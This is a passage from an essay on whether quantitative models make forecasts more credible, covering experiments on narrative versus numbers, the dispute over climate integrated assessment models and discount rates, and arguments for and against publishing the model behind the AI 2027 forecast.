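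The narrative explained why the analysts expected an attack, which gave readers some reason to take the warning more seriously, so it didn't necessarily mislead them. But the analysts' figure should already have reflected that evidence, and readers who trusted the figure therefore had less reason to change their judgment.

In a later experiment, 87 people, nearly all of them graduate or law students, each read four such reports. One had only a narrative, and the other three added a 1%, 5% or 10% chance of an attack and an estimate of the harm. The numbers did not significantly change how widely readers' estimates varied, though Dieckmann had expected them to bring the estimates closer together. Across the dissertation's studies, numbers made forecasts seem more useful, while the narrative had more influence on how likely the attack seemed.

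Readers who were good with numbers relied more on the stated probability, and others relied more on the story. Slides from Decision Research, an institute in Oregon, show the same pattern in 58 highly educated people. *The Use of Narrative Evidence and Explicit Likelihood by Decisionmakers* (Dieckmann, Slovic and Peters, 2009) published their results. These 58 people closely match Dieckmann's 87 in age and sex, so they are probably a subset of that group and not a separate confirmation.

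This evidence fits Marcus's view that *AI 2027* persuades mainly through narrative better than it fits titotal's view that much of its persuasiveness comes from the graphs, but the support is weak. Dieckmann's reports contained nothing like a simulation, which is offered as a reason to believe a forecast, whereas a bare "5%" is part of the forecast itself. The numbers could also make a source look competent without making its warning more alarming, since 5% is a low probability. An appendix might likewise make the forecasters look competent, so that readers take their story more seriously.

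### What happens when people read about AI

Menon and Zhang (2025), in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, came closest to varying a number in an AI forecast. They told 2,440 American adults that experts expected job-threatening AI in 2026, 2030 or 2060, or gave them no date. On average, reading a forecast raised concern about unemployment, but earlier dates generally didn't raise it more. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 version significantly increased worry about losing a job, perhaps because it seemed more credible. If so, an early date may make a forecast less believable, which could offset the effect of its urgency. This explanation is a guess, since the study didn't test how credible people found the forecasts.

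Arguments about extinction also do little to change people's minds. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports an informal poll by the research group AI Impacts. People estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something close to it, read one argument, and estimated again. About 65% gave the same answer, 20% went up and 15% went down. The poll included a control "argument" that AI might contribute a lot to music production, and people found it more compelling than most of the real arguments.

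The argument from expert opinion did worst. It mentioned experts who put substantial probability on extinction, "e.g. 5%", while participants' own average was 24%. A commenter suggested that the figure had pulled participants' estimates down towards it. If so, participants used the number as information, which worked against the person citing it.

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment, led by Tabi Ward, in which 1,794 people read a short story about an AI harm. Some versions followed one victim and others gave statistics on the scale of the problem. Both raised concern, but the single-victim stories raised it slightly more, apparently because they were more vivid. However, the experiment measured concern about AI risks, and someone can become more concerned about deepfakes without changing any forecast.

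Other experiments have varied the subject or the wording. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme for mobilizing them. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) compared people's views before and after they read briefing packets, only some of which described AI in human terms. In *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, about half of 42 members of a LessWrong chat group considered an imaginary crisis with China before estimating the chances of cooperation. That sample is much too small to settle anything.

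A search found no experiments that gave people an AI scenario with and without its quantitative backing and then measured belief. Such an experiment would be fairly cheap to run. Participants would state the probability of a specific event by a specific date, then a week later read one version of a scenario and answer again. The scenario should have four versions: one with sound quantitative backing, one with faulty backing, one with no backing, and one with an appendix in plain prose, to separate the effect of numbers from that of length. The sound and faulty models would have to produce the same date. Otherwise, a difference in belief might only reflect a difference in the forecast.

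About 400 readers per group would give the experiment an 80% chance of detecting a true five-point difference between two groups, if people's changes in probability had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. Titotal would be right about readers if both models raised belief equally, and by more than the prose did. If only the sound model raised belief, readers could tell good backing from bad. The researchers should publish the full spread of changes as well as the average.

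## What did the dispute over climate-economy models establish?

Climate economists have argued for decades about integrated assessment models (IAMs), which join a model of the economy to a model of the climate and turn uncertain assumptions about the distant future into exact figures. Governments have used IAMs to estimate the social cost of carbon, which is the damage, in dollars, that one more ton of carbon dioxide causes. Critics of IAMs make much the same complaint that titotal makes about *AI 2027*, but they have had far longer to inspect the models, change the inputs and compare old projections with events.

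### How a ton of carbon dioxide gets a price

*Integrated Assessment Models of Climate Change* (Nordhaus, 2017) describes how emissions from economic activity build up in the atmosphere and change the climate, affecting people and nature. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist, built one of the first integrated assessment models and shared a Nobel Prize in 2018 for this work.

Modelers price a ton of emissions by running the whole chain twice, adding some extra emissions in one year of the second run. Those emissions make the economy slightly poorer in later years. Modelers convert each year's loss into today's money, add up the losses and divide the total by the number of extra tons.

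A working group of US agencies began estimating the social cost of carbon in 2009. *Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Metcalf and Stock, 2017) explains that the group used three existing models, DICE, PAGE and FUND. It ran each model with five sets of assumptions about growth, population and emissions. For each combination, it drew 10,000 random values of climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows when carbon dioxide doubles. That made 150,000 runs for each of three discount rates, which convert future losses into today's money. In the group's 2016 update, a ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 cost an average of $12 at a rate of 5%, $42 at 3% and $62 at 2.5%. Agencies treated $42 as the central estimate.

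### $1,000 of damage in 100 years

Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, made the best-known attack on these models in *Climate Change Policy* (2013), where he concluded that we learn "very little" from them. He argued that modelers arbitrarily choose some inputs that have huge effects, that the equations for damage have no foundation, and that the models provide no information about catastrophe, which matters most. He called the impression of knowledge and precision they create "illusory and misleading".

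His main example of an arbitrary input is the discount rate, which works like an interest rate in reverse. Economists divide the damage expected in 100 years by (1 + rate)¹⁰⁰ to find what it is worth today.

| Discount rate | Value today of $1,000 of damage in 100 years |
|---|---|
| 1.5% | $226 |
| 3% | $52 |
| 5% | $8 |

Damage a century from now counts for nearly thirty times as much at a discount rate of 1.5% as at 5%. Most of the harm from today's emissions is decades away, so the choice of rate can affect a model's results more than almost anything else in it.

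Economists often build the rate from three numbers:

discount rate = δ + η × g

Here g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, η is how much less an extra dollar is worth to people who are already richer, and δ is how much less we care about welfare merely because it comes later. Nicholas Stern, who led a 2007 review of climate economics, set δ near 0 on ethical grounds and η at 1, which gives a discount rate of about 2% if growth is 2%. Nordhaus tried to match market data and set δ at 1.5% and η at 2, which gives 5.5% at the same growth. Stern's conclusions implied a social cost of carbon above $200 a ton, and Nordhaus's implied about $20 or less. Pindyck observed that Stern would also have found a low cost if he had used Nordhaus's inputs.

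This shows that the answer depends heavily on the inputs, but δ is not quite arbitrary. It reflects a moral choice about how much weight to give people who aren't born yet, which no measurement can settle. A minister can use a model that reports one price for each rate to see how much the price depends on that choice. The problem arises when one price is quoted without the others. A carbon-fee bill introduced in the US Congress in 2014 started at $42 a ton, and its sponsors' press release described this as following the government's central estimate.

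Pindyck later went further and wrote that once you have chosen the discount rate, you hardly need a model. That seems too strong, because Metcalf and Stock report striking differences between the three models, with FUND consistently estimating less damage than the others.

### Damage that nobody has observed

A damage function says how much economic output a given amount of warming destroys. In simplified form, the one in DICE is

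share of output lost = 1 − 1 / (1 + aT²)

where T is the warming in degrees Celsius and a is a number that the modeler picks. This is a quadratic function because it depends on T squared. Pindyck's objection is that no theory gives the equation this shape and no data fix the value of a. Modelers usually choose values that produce a loss of 1% or 2% at 2 °C and of 2% to 4% at 3 °C or 4 °C, because those figures match common opinion. Some of them cite the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which in 2007 gave a loss of 1% to 5% at 4 °C. But the panel had taken that range from a survey of IAMs. A reader who followed the citation would think that independent evidence supported the model.

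The table shows how much the shape matters by comparing the quadratic function with a cubic one, which uses T³. Both are set to give a 2% loss of output at 3 °C.

| Warming | Loss, quadratic | Loss, cubic |
|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| 3 °C | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 4 °C | 3.5% | 4.6% |
| 5 °C | 5.4% | 8.6% |
| 7 °C | 10.0% | 20.6% |

Up to 4 °C the two loss curves are so close that common opinion about damage gives no reason to prefer either. At 7 °C one gives twice the loss of the other. Even the larger loss looks mild for such a drastic change in the climate. An economy that grows by 2% a year is 7.2 times as large after a century, or 6.5 times as large with the quadratic loss at 7 °C. No data support that reassuring result, which comes from extending a curve well beyond the temperatures for which anyone had an opinion about damage.

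Both functions also assume that warming lowers the level of output but not its growth rate. Pindyck cites a study of 136 countries which found that higher temperatures reduce growth. If warming cut growth from 2% a year to 1.5%, the economy after a century would be 4.4 times its starting size instead of 7.2 times, or almost 40% smaller than it would otherwise have been.

### Why random draws don't repair the model

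*The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (Pindyck, 2015), a working paper that a journal published in 2017, argues that running a Monte Carlo simulation "would buy us nothing", even though it lets modelers admit their ignorance by giving each unknown parameter a range, as in the nine-run example earlier.

If a in the quadratic function varies from half its value to double, the loss at 7 °C ranges from about 5% to about 18%. Even a million random values of a from that range would not produce the cubic function's 21%, because the function is still quadratic each time. A chart of the results would show a wide spread that seems to represent the uncertainty fairly but leaves out the possibility that the equation has the wrong shape. A modeler could include both shapes, but would then have to decide how likely each one is, again without data.

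The choice of range causes a similar problem. Pindyck took three plausible probability distributions for future warming and adjusted them to have the same average and variance. They still implied very different amounts that society should pay to avoid the warming, because their probabilities of extreme temperatures differed.

This is a problem even for climate sensitivity, where modelers have physics to draw on. Warming sets off feedbacks that cause more warming. If f is the strength of those feedbacks, then

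climate sensitivity = warming without feedbacks / (1 − f)

If doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 1.2 °C without feedbacks, then f = 0.6 gives 3 °C of warming, f = 0.7 gives 4 °C and f = 0.8 gives 6 °C. Equal steps in f produce larger and larger steps in temperature, so a small error in f can become a large error in the estimated warming. The US working group used a distribution that assumes uncertainty about f follows a bell curve, and Pindyck points out that nobody knows whether it does.

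So the 150,000 runs, like the nine in the earlier example, showed what the assumptions implied but added no evidence for them. Pindyck's "nothing" is fair for a damage function with no empirical support, but less fair where measurements limit the range of the draws, because the spread of results then reflects real uncertainty.

### The energy model that returned its inputs

Bill Keepin had made a harsher charge against a different model thirty years earlier. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research centre near Vienna, had spent seven years and about $6.5 million on a study of the world's energy future that involved more than 140 scientists. The study's scenarios to 2030 came from three linked computer models. One widely publicised conclusion implied building a nuclear power plant every few days for 50 years.

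Keepin (1983), in *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios*, tried to reproduce the model's results with a hand calculator. For the region containing Western Europe and Japan, he looked up how much oil the IIASA team had assumed was available at each price and how fast it had allowed producers to extract it. He used up the cheapest oil first, at the maximum rate, and then moved to the next cheapest. The model's published results fell almost exactly on the lines he had sketched. For coal and natural gas, the model's output simply matched the ceilings on production and imports that the team had entered.

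He also found the results fragile. The model was designed to find the cheapest mix of technologies, so a tiny difference in cost could change the mix. Fast breeder reactors, which produce more nuclear fuel than they use, had a large role because of a 2% cost advantage that the team assumed would begin 25 years later. Keepin (1984) concluded in *A technical appraisal of the IIASA energy scenarios* that the study's findings rested on opinion, "despite the appearance of analytical rigor".

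Wolf Häfele, who had led the study, replied with a colleague in Häfele and Rogner (1984), which reused Keepin's title, *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios*, with a question mark added. They wrote that they had never meant the models to forecast. They had used them to keep many assumptions about seven world regions consistent, so that one region could not import coal that no other region could export. "There is nothing easier than a solved problem," they wrote, and they argued that the answers looked obvious to Keepin only because others had already found the inputs.

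Häfele and Rogner also found an error in Keepin's claim that in North America a 16% rise in nuclear costs, with a 7% increase in the limit on coal, would eliminate nuclear power by 2030. He had actually increased the coal limit by almost 40% by that year. When they reran the model with the changes he had described, nuclear power survived, but nuclear electricity in 2030 fell from 491 gigawatts to 160, and electricity from coal rose from 52 to 382. The rerun refutes Keepin's claim that nuclear power would be eliminated, but it confirms that the model's result was fragile.

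The consistency defence has merit, because checking that seven regions' plans fit together is substantial work and catches real failures. But the check can't turn an assumed ceiling on coal into a finding about coal, and the team had called its conclusions from the scenarios robust.

In *The IIASA Scenarios of 1981 Compared with the IEW Results of 1992* (1993), Leo Schrattenholzer, who had worked on the scenarios himself, checked how the projections had fared. He noted that Keepin and the sociologist Brian Wynne, who wrote a companion article, had mostly criticised how the team derived and presented its results. Wynne thought such models serve more as symbols for gaining authority than as technical tools. The projections had a mixed record on accuracy. The lower of the two main scenarios had tracked the world's energy use well up to 1990, but its projection of nuclear power for 2020 was at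 least three times what forecasters in 1992 typically expected. One would expect this mixed record if a model mostly returns its inputs, because its projections of total demand and nuclear power would then be only as good as the guesses behind them.

### Thousands of projections of solar power

Newer models have made a similar mistake in the other direction. In *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition* (2022), Rupert Way and colleagues collected 2,905 IAM projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but the cost actually fell by about 15% a year. Over ten years, the average projection implied a fall of about a quarter, while the actual fall was about four-fifths.

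Nearly 3,000 projections were all below 6%, but their agreement was weak evidence of an upper limit because the modelers shared assumptions. Many models included a floor below which solar costs could not fall or a limit on how quickly solar power could spread. A policymaker who saw the projections might still reasonably have taken 6% as a safe upper limit.

*Some Contributions of Integrated Assessment Models of Global Climate Change* (Weyant, 2017) distinguishes detailed models, which represent ways of cutting emissions one by one, from highly simplified ones like DICE, which weigh total costs against total damage. The solar projections are mainly a problem for the detailed models, so they don't bear directly on the social cost of carbon. They also don't show that modelling technology is hopeless. Way and colleagues' remedy was another model, fitted to the past costs of many technologies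 and tested on data not used in the fitting.

### What the defenders conceded

Weyant, Nordhaus, and Metcalf and Stock all accept that the uncertainty is large. According to Metcalf and Stock, Weyant attributes it more to gaps in scientific and economic knowledge than to flaws in the models, and wants modelers to report it better. He is probably right about the source of the uncertainty, but his argument answers only half of Pindyck's complaint, because an official can still get a figure of $42 from a model that accurately reflects poor knowledge.

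Nordhaus, who built DICE, and the model's harshest critic agree that the economic half of the model is the weak one. Nordhaus has called the damage function a major source of uncertainty. In *Evolution of modeling of the economics of global warming* (2018), he noted that economists can't apply standard statistical tests to IAMs, so he examined how much DICE had changed over 25 years. The largest revisions were in the economic parts, including damage and the social cost of carbon, while the climate science had changed much less.

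Metcalf and Stock offer a more practical defence. Regulators have to compare the costs and benefits of a rule, and leaving out the harm from emissions values it at zero, which nobody defends. They report that in 2006, before the working group existed, the regulator of fuel economy gave emissions no value because estimates varied so much. A court rejected this, and in 2008 the regulator proposed $7 a ton, the average of a global estimate of $14 and a value of zero for damage to the United States alone. Whatever its faults, the working group's method was better than these earlier approaches.

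Metcalf and Stock also expect the inputs to improve. Researchers have combined property values, elevation maps and hurricane tracks to estimate losses on the US East Coast, and have measured how heat affects health, crime and productivity at work. Pindyck knew of such research but objected that it covers short periods and small changes in temperature, so it can't show what 5 °C of warming would do. The new studies can improve estimates for moderate warming, but Pindyck has a point about extreme warming, and Metcalf and Stock themselves suggest that modelers may need to calculate the cost of catastrophe separately.

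### Experts produce numbers too

Pindyck did not conclude that governments should wait. He favoured a carbon tax, and proposed that experts estimate the chance of a climate catastrophe directly, without a damage function. His example gives a 20% chance of losing 10% of output in 50 years, a 10% chance of losing 30%, and a 5% chance of losing 50%. The expected loss is

0.2 × 10% + 0.1 × 30% + 0.05 × 50% = 7.5% of output.

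Discounting this loss to the present, and dividing it by the emissions cuts needed to prevent it, gives a social cost of carbon.

Pindyck's method is easy to follow, and anyone can see where it relies on judgment, but that judgment still determines the answer. Raising the chance of the worst outcome from 5% to 10% increases the expected loss from 7.5% to 10%. The discount rate still matters too. A loss 50 years from now is worth more than five times as much today at a rate of 1.5% as at 5%. Pindyck admits that his calculation is itself a model, but claims that it involves less pretence.

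Metcalf and Stock object that a panel of experts would be hard to replicate and open to political pressure, since governments tend to balance such panels by viewpoint. They also say that Pindyck seems to want to bar the experts from using IAMs, which would exclude many of the most knowledgeable people. The first two objections are serious, but the third is mistaken, because Pindyck's 2015 paper says it is fine for experts to base their opinions on IAMs.

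Pindyck later ran a survey of this kind, reported in *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited* (2019). The answers implied $200 a ton or more, though the experts disagreed widely. When he removed outliers and kept only the more confident experts, the figure fell to between $80 and $100. Asking experts makes the judgment visible, but it doesn't make it more reliable. Choosing whose answers to count could halve the result, much as changing the discount rate can in an IAM.

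### Did the number win over governments?

Pindyck claimed that IAMs can "fool policy-makers". He compared them with the *Limits to Growth* models of the 1970s, which he believed people had trusted partly because they needed a computer, but he did not test his claim. The history of the social cost of carbon provides some evidence for it and some against it.

Courts took the social cost of carbon seriously. In 2014 a federal judge in Colorado overturned approval for a coal-mine expansion because officials had said no method existed for counting its climate costs, even though the working group's method was available. But Metcalf and Stock knew of no major regulation for which the social cost of carbon had been the deciding factor.

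The modelling also didn't protect the social cost of carbon from politicians who disliked it. In March 2017, soon after the National Academies had recommended improvements to the method, President Trump disbanded the working group and withdrew its reports (*Rethinking the Social Cost of Carbon Dioxide*, Issues in Science and Technology). His agencies then counted only damage inside the United States and used values of a few dollars a ton. The Biden administration restored the earlier estimate in 2021, at $51 a ton after inflation. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency raised it to $190, using newer research on damage and a discount rate of 2%. Trump disbanded the group again in January 2025, and that May the White House budget office told agencies to leave the number out of their decisions unless the law plainly required it. State governments have also used it in policies on electric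 vehicles and renewable energy, according to a critical paper by the think tank NCEA (2025).

These officials seem to have understood well which inputs moved the number, and they changed those inputs to suit their policies. If the model had fooled them, they would presumably have stuck with its answer. Their behaviour is closer to another of Pindyck's warnings, that a modeler can get almost any desired result and use it to legitimise an opinion. Nobody in this dispute tested whether the public noticed how much had changed when the president changed.

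### From carbon to AI

Some AI forecasters have adopted the climate economists' term "integrated assessment model." The research group Epoch AI used it in the subtitle of *GATE*, its 2025 model of AI automation. In *GATE*, investment in computing power increases the share of work that AI can do, which increases economic growth, and that growth pays for more computing power. The step from computing power to automated work has the same role as the damage function in DICE. Modelers can compare that step with what AI does today, but they have never observed an economy in which AI does most of the work.

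Forecasts of AI dates have the same problem as the quadratic and the cubic, because two curves that nearly match over the available data can diverge widely later. Suppose the length of task an AI can complete takes six months to double the first time. If every later doubling also takes six months, 20 doublings take ten years. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, 20 doublings take about four years and five months, and the formula gives an infinite task length after five years. The first two doublings would take 12 months on one curve and 11.4 on the other, a difference that would be hard to detect in noisy data.

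*AI 2027*'s timelines model gave substantial weight to an accelerating curve. In an online discussion, one reader attacked this by comparing it to climate researchers making the impact of carbon explode in 2028 because of what they thought might be happening on Jupiter. The reader later explained the objection, which was that the forecasters had justified the acceleration by analogy with humans, who are not language models.

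Eli Lifland replied that climate change is fundamentally easier to model on solid quantitative grounds than the arrival of AGI. He said he was far from an expert, but that even climate forecasters seemed to disagree about parameters for qualitative reasons. He added that forecasts containing intuitive estimates are common and often useful.

He was right about the physics of climate. But his own model is more like the economic half of an IAM, and the climate modelers had no stronger basis for that half than he had for his model. AI forecasters do have one advantage over them, because a forecast for 2027 can be checked within a few years, while nobody alive today is likely to see how an economy copes with 7 °C of warming.

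The reader did not object to publishing such models, but wanted them to begin with the assumptions that largely determine the answer and with tests of how the answer changes without those assumptions. Lifland agreed that an ideal version would have included more of these tests, but said they would have taken much longer and guessed that the broad conclusion about 2027 would have stayed the same. The reader, who had been rerunning parts of the code, thought the conclusion would have changed.

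## What is the case for putting a model behind a story?

Pindyck thought economists trusted formal models of climate change too much. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, made nearly the opposite complaint about people who warn that AI could destroy humanity. He said on the podcast EconTalk in 2023 that nobody had produced a model of AI risk in about 20 years of serious discussion. People worried about climate change or COVID, he said, can point to models that others can inspect, dislike and test against data. He urged those who warn about AI to publish in peer-reviewed journals.

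Cowen was exaggerating, because a year earlier the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith had published a report that split the risk into six steps and multiplied their probabilities. But Cowen wanted something closer to economics, and his complaint suggests that forecasters can lose credibility, at least with economists, if they have no formal model. Adding a model to a story, however, invites titotal's objection.

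### Hidden assumptions and written ones

Joshua Epstein, who builds computer simulations of societies, gave the most general defence of modelling in *Why Model?* (2008). His reply to people who question the need for models is "You are a modeler." He argues that anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a war will unfold is using a model, but one whose assumptions are hidden and haven't been checked for consistency or against data. When these people ask whether he can validate his model, he asks whether they can validate theirs. He concludes that we can't avoid using models and can only choose whether to write them down.

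Suppose a sceptic says that AI won't match the best programmers until 2040. If the six doublings in the earlier example, from one-hour to 64-hour tasks, take until then, each takes 30 months. If measurements show that recent doublings took six months, the sceptic must explain why progress will become five times slower, or argue that 64-hour tasks are the wrong target. Either answer gives other people a definite claim to dispute, which the date alone did not.

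Researchers can also do sensitivity analysis on a written model, changing the inputs and measuring how much the output changes. Epstein doesn't see how anyone could do that with a model in their head.

His argument shows that a written model is easier to examine, but not that it is more accurate. The written model may also differ from the one the forecaster relies on. Someone could come to expect superhuman AI in 2027 after years of conversations with colleagues, then write equations that return 2027. A critic could refute every equation without addressing the reason for the belief. One reader who defended *AI 2027* against titotal described its appendix on dates similarly, as a check that the authors' worldview didn't contradict reasonable assumptions rather than as the source of that worldview.

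Epstein also lists 16 reasons to build a model other than prediction. Plate tectonics, for example, explains earthquakes, though nobody can use it to predict when the next one will strike. A model of AI progress could likewise help identify the most important uncertainties even if its dates were worthless. But a forecaster who publishes the dates is making a prediction, and those 16 reasons don't support it.

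### Made-up numbers as a check on intuition

Twelve years before he co-wrote *AI 2027*, Scott Alexander argued that even invented numbers can improve on intuition. His main example in Slate Star Codex's *If It’s Worth Doing, It’s Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics* (2013) is a well-known problem about breast cancer screening. In the usual version, 1% of the women screened have cancer. The test detects 80% of cancers, but also gives a positive result to 9.6% of women without cancer. Among 10,000 women, 80 of the 100 with cancer test positive, and so do about 950 of the 9,900 without it. The chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer is therefore

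80 / (80 + 950) ≈ 7.8%.

Most doctors guess about 80%. A doctor who can't remember how common breast cancer is might guess 5%, which is five times too high. The same calculation would then give about 30%, which is wrong but much closer than 80%. The doctor's guess at how common the cancer is would have to be above 32% before the calculation did worse than intuition.

The example works because the formula is certainly right and the doctor had to invent only one of its three inputs. A forecaster who models AI progress must also guess the formula, as the climate economists did with the damage function. If the formula is wrong, the forecast may be less accurate than intuition, even when the arithmetic is correct. Alexander himself recommended made-up models as a second opinion, because they leave out common sense but their errors differ from ours.

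Commenters at Slate Star Codex quickly raised the problem of unearned authority. One wrote that if someone says a computer has a "0.05 probability" of breaking down each month, listeners will assume the figure came from a technical manual, whereas they would understand from "a fairly small chance" that nobody had looked into it. Alexander agreed that people should clearly label made-up numbers as made up. Another commenter wanted a sensitivity analysis every time, but a third feared that this rule would discourage people from using numbers at all.

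Lifland later acknowledged that the *AI 2027* timelines appendix had no prominent statement that it depended on many debatable parameter choices. He thought that showing three different forecasts together partly conveyed this. He hesitated to add a disclaimer because people outside his circle might then dismiss the forecast as useless. They might overreact, but if readers would trust the forecast less after learning where its numbers came from, some of their current trust may be unearned.

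### Formulas that beat the experts they copied

Psychologists have much stronger evidence that formulas can improve on judgment. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes reviewed studies in which people judged many similar cases. In one, 29 clinical psychologists read the personality-test scores of 861 psychiatric patients and predicted whether each patient would turn out to have a psychosis or a neurosis. Researchers then built a formula to imitate each psychologist. It multiplied each of a patient's scores by a weight derived from that psychologist's judgments, then added up the results.

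The table gives the average correlation between predictions and outcomes in four of the studies, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| What people predicted | Judges | Formulas imitating the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
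| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The imitations beat the judges in every row. One explanation is that people are inconsistent, so irrelevant details affect their verdicts, while a formula treats the same evidence the same way every time. But formulas with random weights did about as well as the imitations, provided that each weight had the right sign, and equal weights did better still. The judges therefore contributed mainly by knowing which facts mattered and in which direction. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing what to look at but combine the information badly. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Their overall severity ratings didn't predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that used the features they had recorded did.

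The studies seem to favour asking AI experts for inputs and letting a computer combine them, but they all had many similar cases with known outcomes. A formula's consistency helps when people would otherwise judge hundreds of patients inconsistently, and researchers could use the outcomes to see that the formulas did better. Superhuman coding can arrive for the first time only once, so nobody could check a formula for its date against earlier arrivals.

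Dawes recommended formulas even where nobody can measure the outcome, such as a graduate applicant's eventual professional fulfilment. But an admissions committee only has to rank its applicants, and correlation suits ranking because constant errors don't affect it. A formula that dated every AI milestone exactly ten years too early would still correlate perfectly with the true dates.

The weights also matter far less in a simple sum than in most models of AI progress. If X and Y are two unrelated facts measured on the same scale, the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.8, even though the weights are reversed. In the earlier example of 20 doublings, by contrast, a 10% change in the pace of each doubling more than halved the forecast.

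One of Dawes's cases shows a different benefit that doesn't depend on known outcomes. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, and civil-liberties groups objected. Both sides argued for or against particular bullets. Two researchers asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve, then had ballistics experts score each bullet for stopping power, risk of serious injury and danger to bystanders. They gave the three equal weight and found a bullet that had more stopping power than the standard one and was less likely to injure people. The city council accepted it. The exact weights weren't very important, because any weighting would have picked one of the eight bullets that were not clearly inferior to another. The method helped by separating questions about values from questions about ballistics. A written AI forecast could help in the same way if two people who disagreed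 about dates used it to discover that they disagreed about only one input.

### Does breaking up a question help?

A model of AI progress replaces one hard question, such as when superhuman coding will arrive, with several smaller ones. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, tested whether this improves estimates. They asked 280 people in Oregon about ten quantities, such as the number of car accidents in the United States each year, and collected 1,078 estimates. Some people guessed the quantity directly, while others estimated several parts, which the researchers combined using a formula. The table shows the typical factor by which people were wrong for six of the ten quantities. A factor of 2 means an estimate of double or half the true figure.

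| Quantity | Direct guess | Broken into parts |
|---|---|---|
| US car accidents a year | 93 | 1.9 |
| World wheat harvest, in bushels | 46 | 6.9 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 34 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11 |
| US bank failures in 1993 | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US a year | 4.9 | 47 |

Breaking up the question improved estimates for five of the six quantities in the millions or billions, but made them worse for three of the four smaller ones. It went badly for the question about immigrants because people were as unsure about each part as about the total, so they had more chances to go wrong.

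Errors in the same direction also multiply. If two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high, and with five such parts the answer is about 150% too high. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, a later review by MacGregor, repeats this warning. The warning matters for AI because someone who is generally too optimistic about progress could easily err in the same direction on every input. On this evidence, breaking a question into parts should help more with the enormous quantities in *AI 2027*'s supplement on computing power than with the number of years until superhuman coding, which people can at least picture.

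Many forecasts of AI risk, including Carlsmith's, multiply probabilities instead of quantities. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a forum post, looked for research on whether this improves forecasts and found very little. It quotes a 2006 review warning that breaking up a question can make forecasts less accurate if the parts are less familiar than the whole, or if answering so many questions tires people out. The review also observed that many proposals for the method rested on faith, or on the audit trail it leaves, which makes a forecast easier to defend. A forecaster can use an audit trail to defend a bad forecast, although it also helps people find mistakes.

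Recent experiments are more encouraging, though the gains are small. In *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano Charreau and colleagues (2026) put 240 people into groups of four to answer questions such as how many steps there are inside the Buenos Aires Obelisk. They told half of the groups to break each problem into parts and the other half to share and combine their first guesses. The groups that broke up the problems made errors about a quarter of a standard deviation smaller. In another experiment with 160 people, the method reduced errors more when people used it in groups than alone. This is mildly good news for a team like the AI Futures Project, but the questions were about existing facts rather than the future.

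Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had an AI forecast the answers to 500 questions about late 2025. The researchers work at FutureSearch, which also contributed to *AI 2027*. In one version of the test, the AI also researched and forecast three to five subquestions for each question. This improved its Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 for yes, 0 for no), from 0.141 to 0.132. Lower is better, and always saying 50% would score 0.25. But the subquestions also gave the AI more research to work with, some of it gathered two days later, so the gain may not come from breaking up the question. All the questions had answers within about ten weeks, whereas errors in a forecast of AI progress can accumulate for years.

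### Publishing the "least bad" model

In a reply to titotal on behalf of himself and Kokotajlo, Lifland said the AI Futures Project published its model to be transparent about where the dates in *AI 2027* came from, so that others could criticise them. The group also considered the model the "least bad" one available, and thought that even a flawed model could inform people and give them something to build on. Lifland invited others to do better.

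A model can also show how much a particular disagreement matters. In the original version, Lifland gave a 45% chance that the length of tasks AIs can do would grow faster than exponentially even before AIs began to speed up AI research. He wrote that someone who was sure this wouldn't happen should think superhuman coding by the end of 2027 significantly less likely, but would still give it more than a 10% chance if they accepted the rest of the model. The work also changed the forecasters' minds, and Lifland reported that it was a significant reason for Kokotajlo moving his forecast to 2028.

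Transparency worked as its defenders say it should, since titotal found mistakes in the *AI 2027* model and the team paid a $500 bounty for them. But writing assumptions down helps only if someone competent checks them. titotal was at first content to ignore *AI 2027* and wait for its predictions to fail, and examined the code only because the story kept spreading, helped by a YouTube video with millions of views. Most of those viewers had therefore formed an opinion before the check, and a less famous model might never have been checked.

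A critic who argued that a bad model can be worse than none pointed to a case from economics. In 2010 Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that rich countries with public debt above 90% of national income had grown by an average of −0.1% a year. Politicians cited the finding in support of spending cuts. Three years later a graduate student, Thomas Herndon, obtained their spreadsheet and discovered that one formula left out five of the 20 countries. After he and two colleagues corrected this and changed some other choices in the calculation, the average was 2.2%. The critic was right that the original figure had authority it didn't deserve. But the error went undetected while outsiders lacked the spreadsheet, and Herndon found it once he could look. The case is as good an argument for publishing a model's workings as it is against trusting unchecked models.

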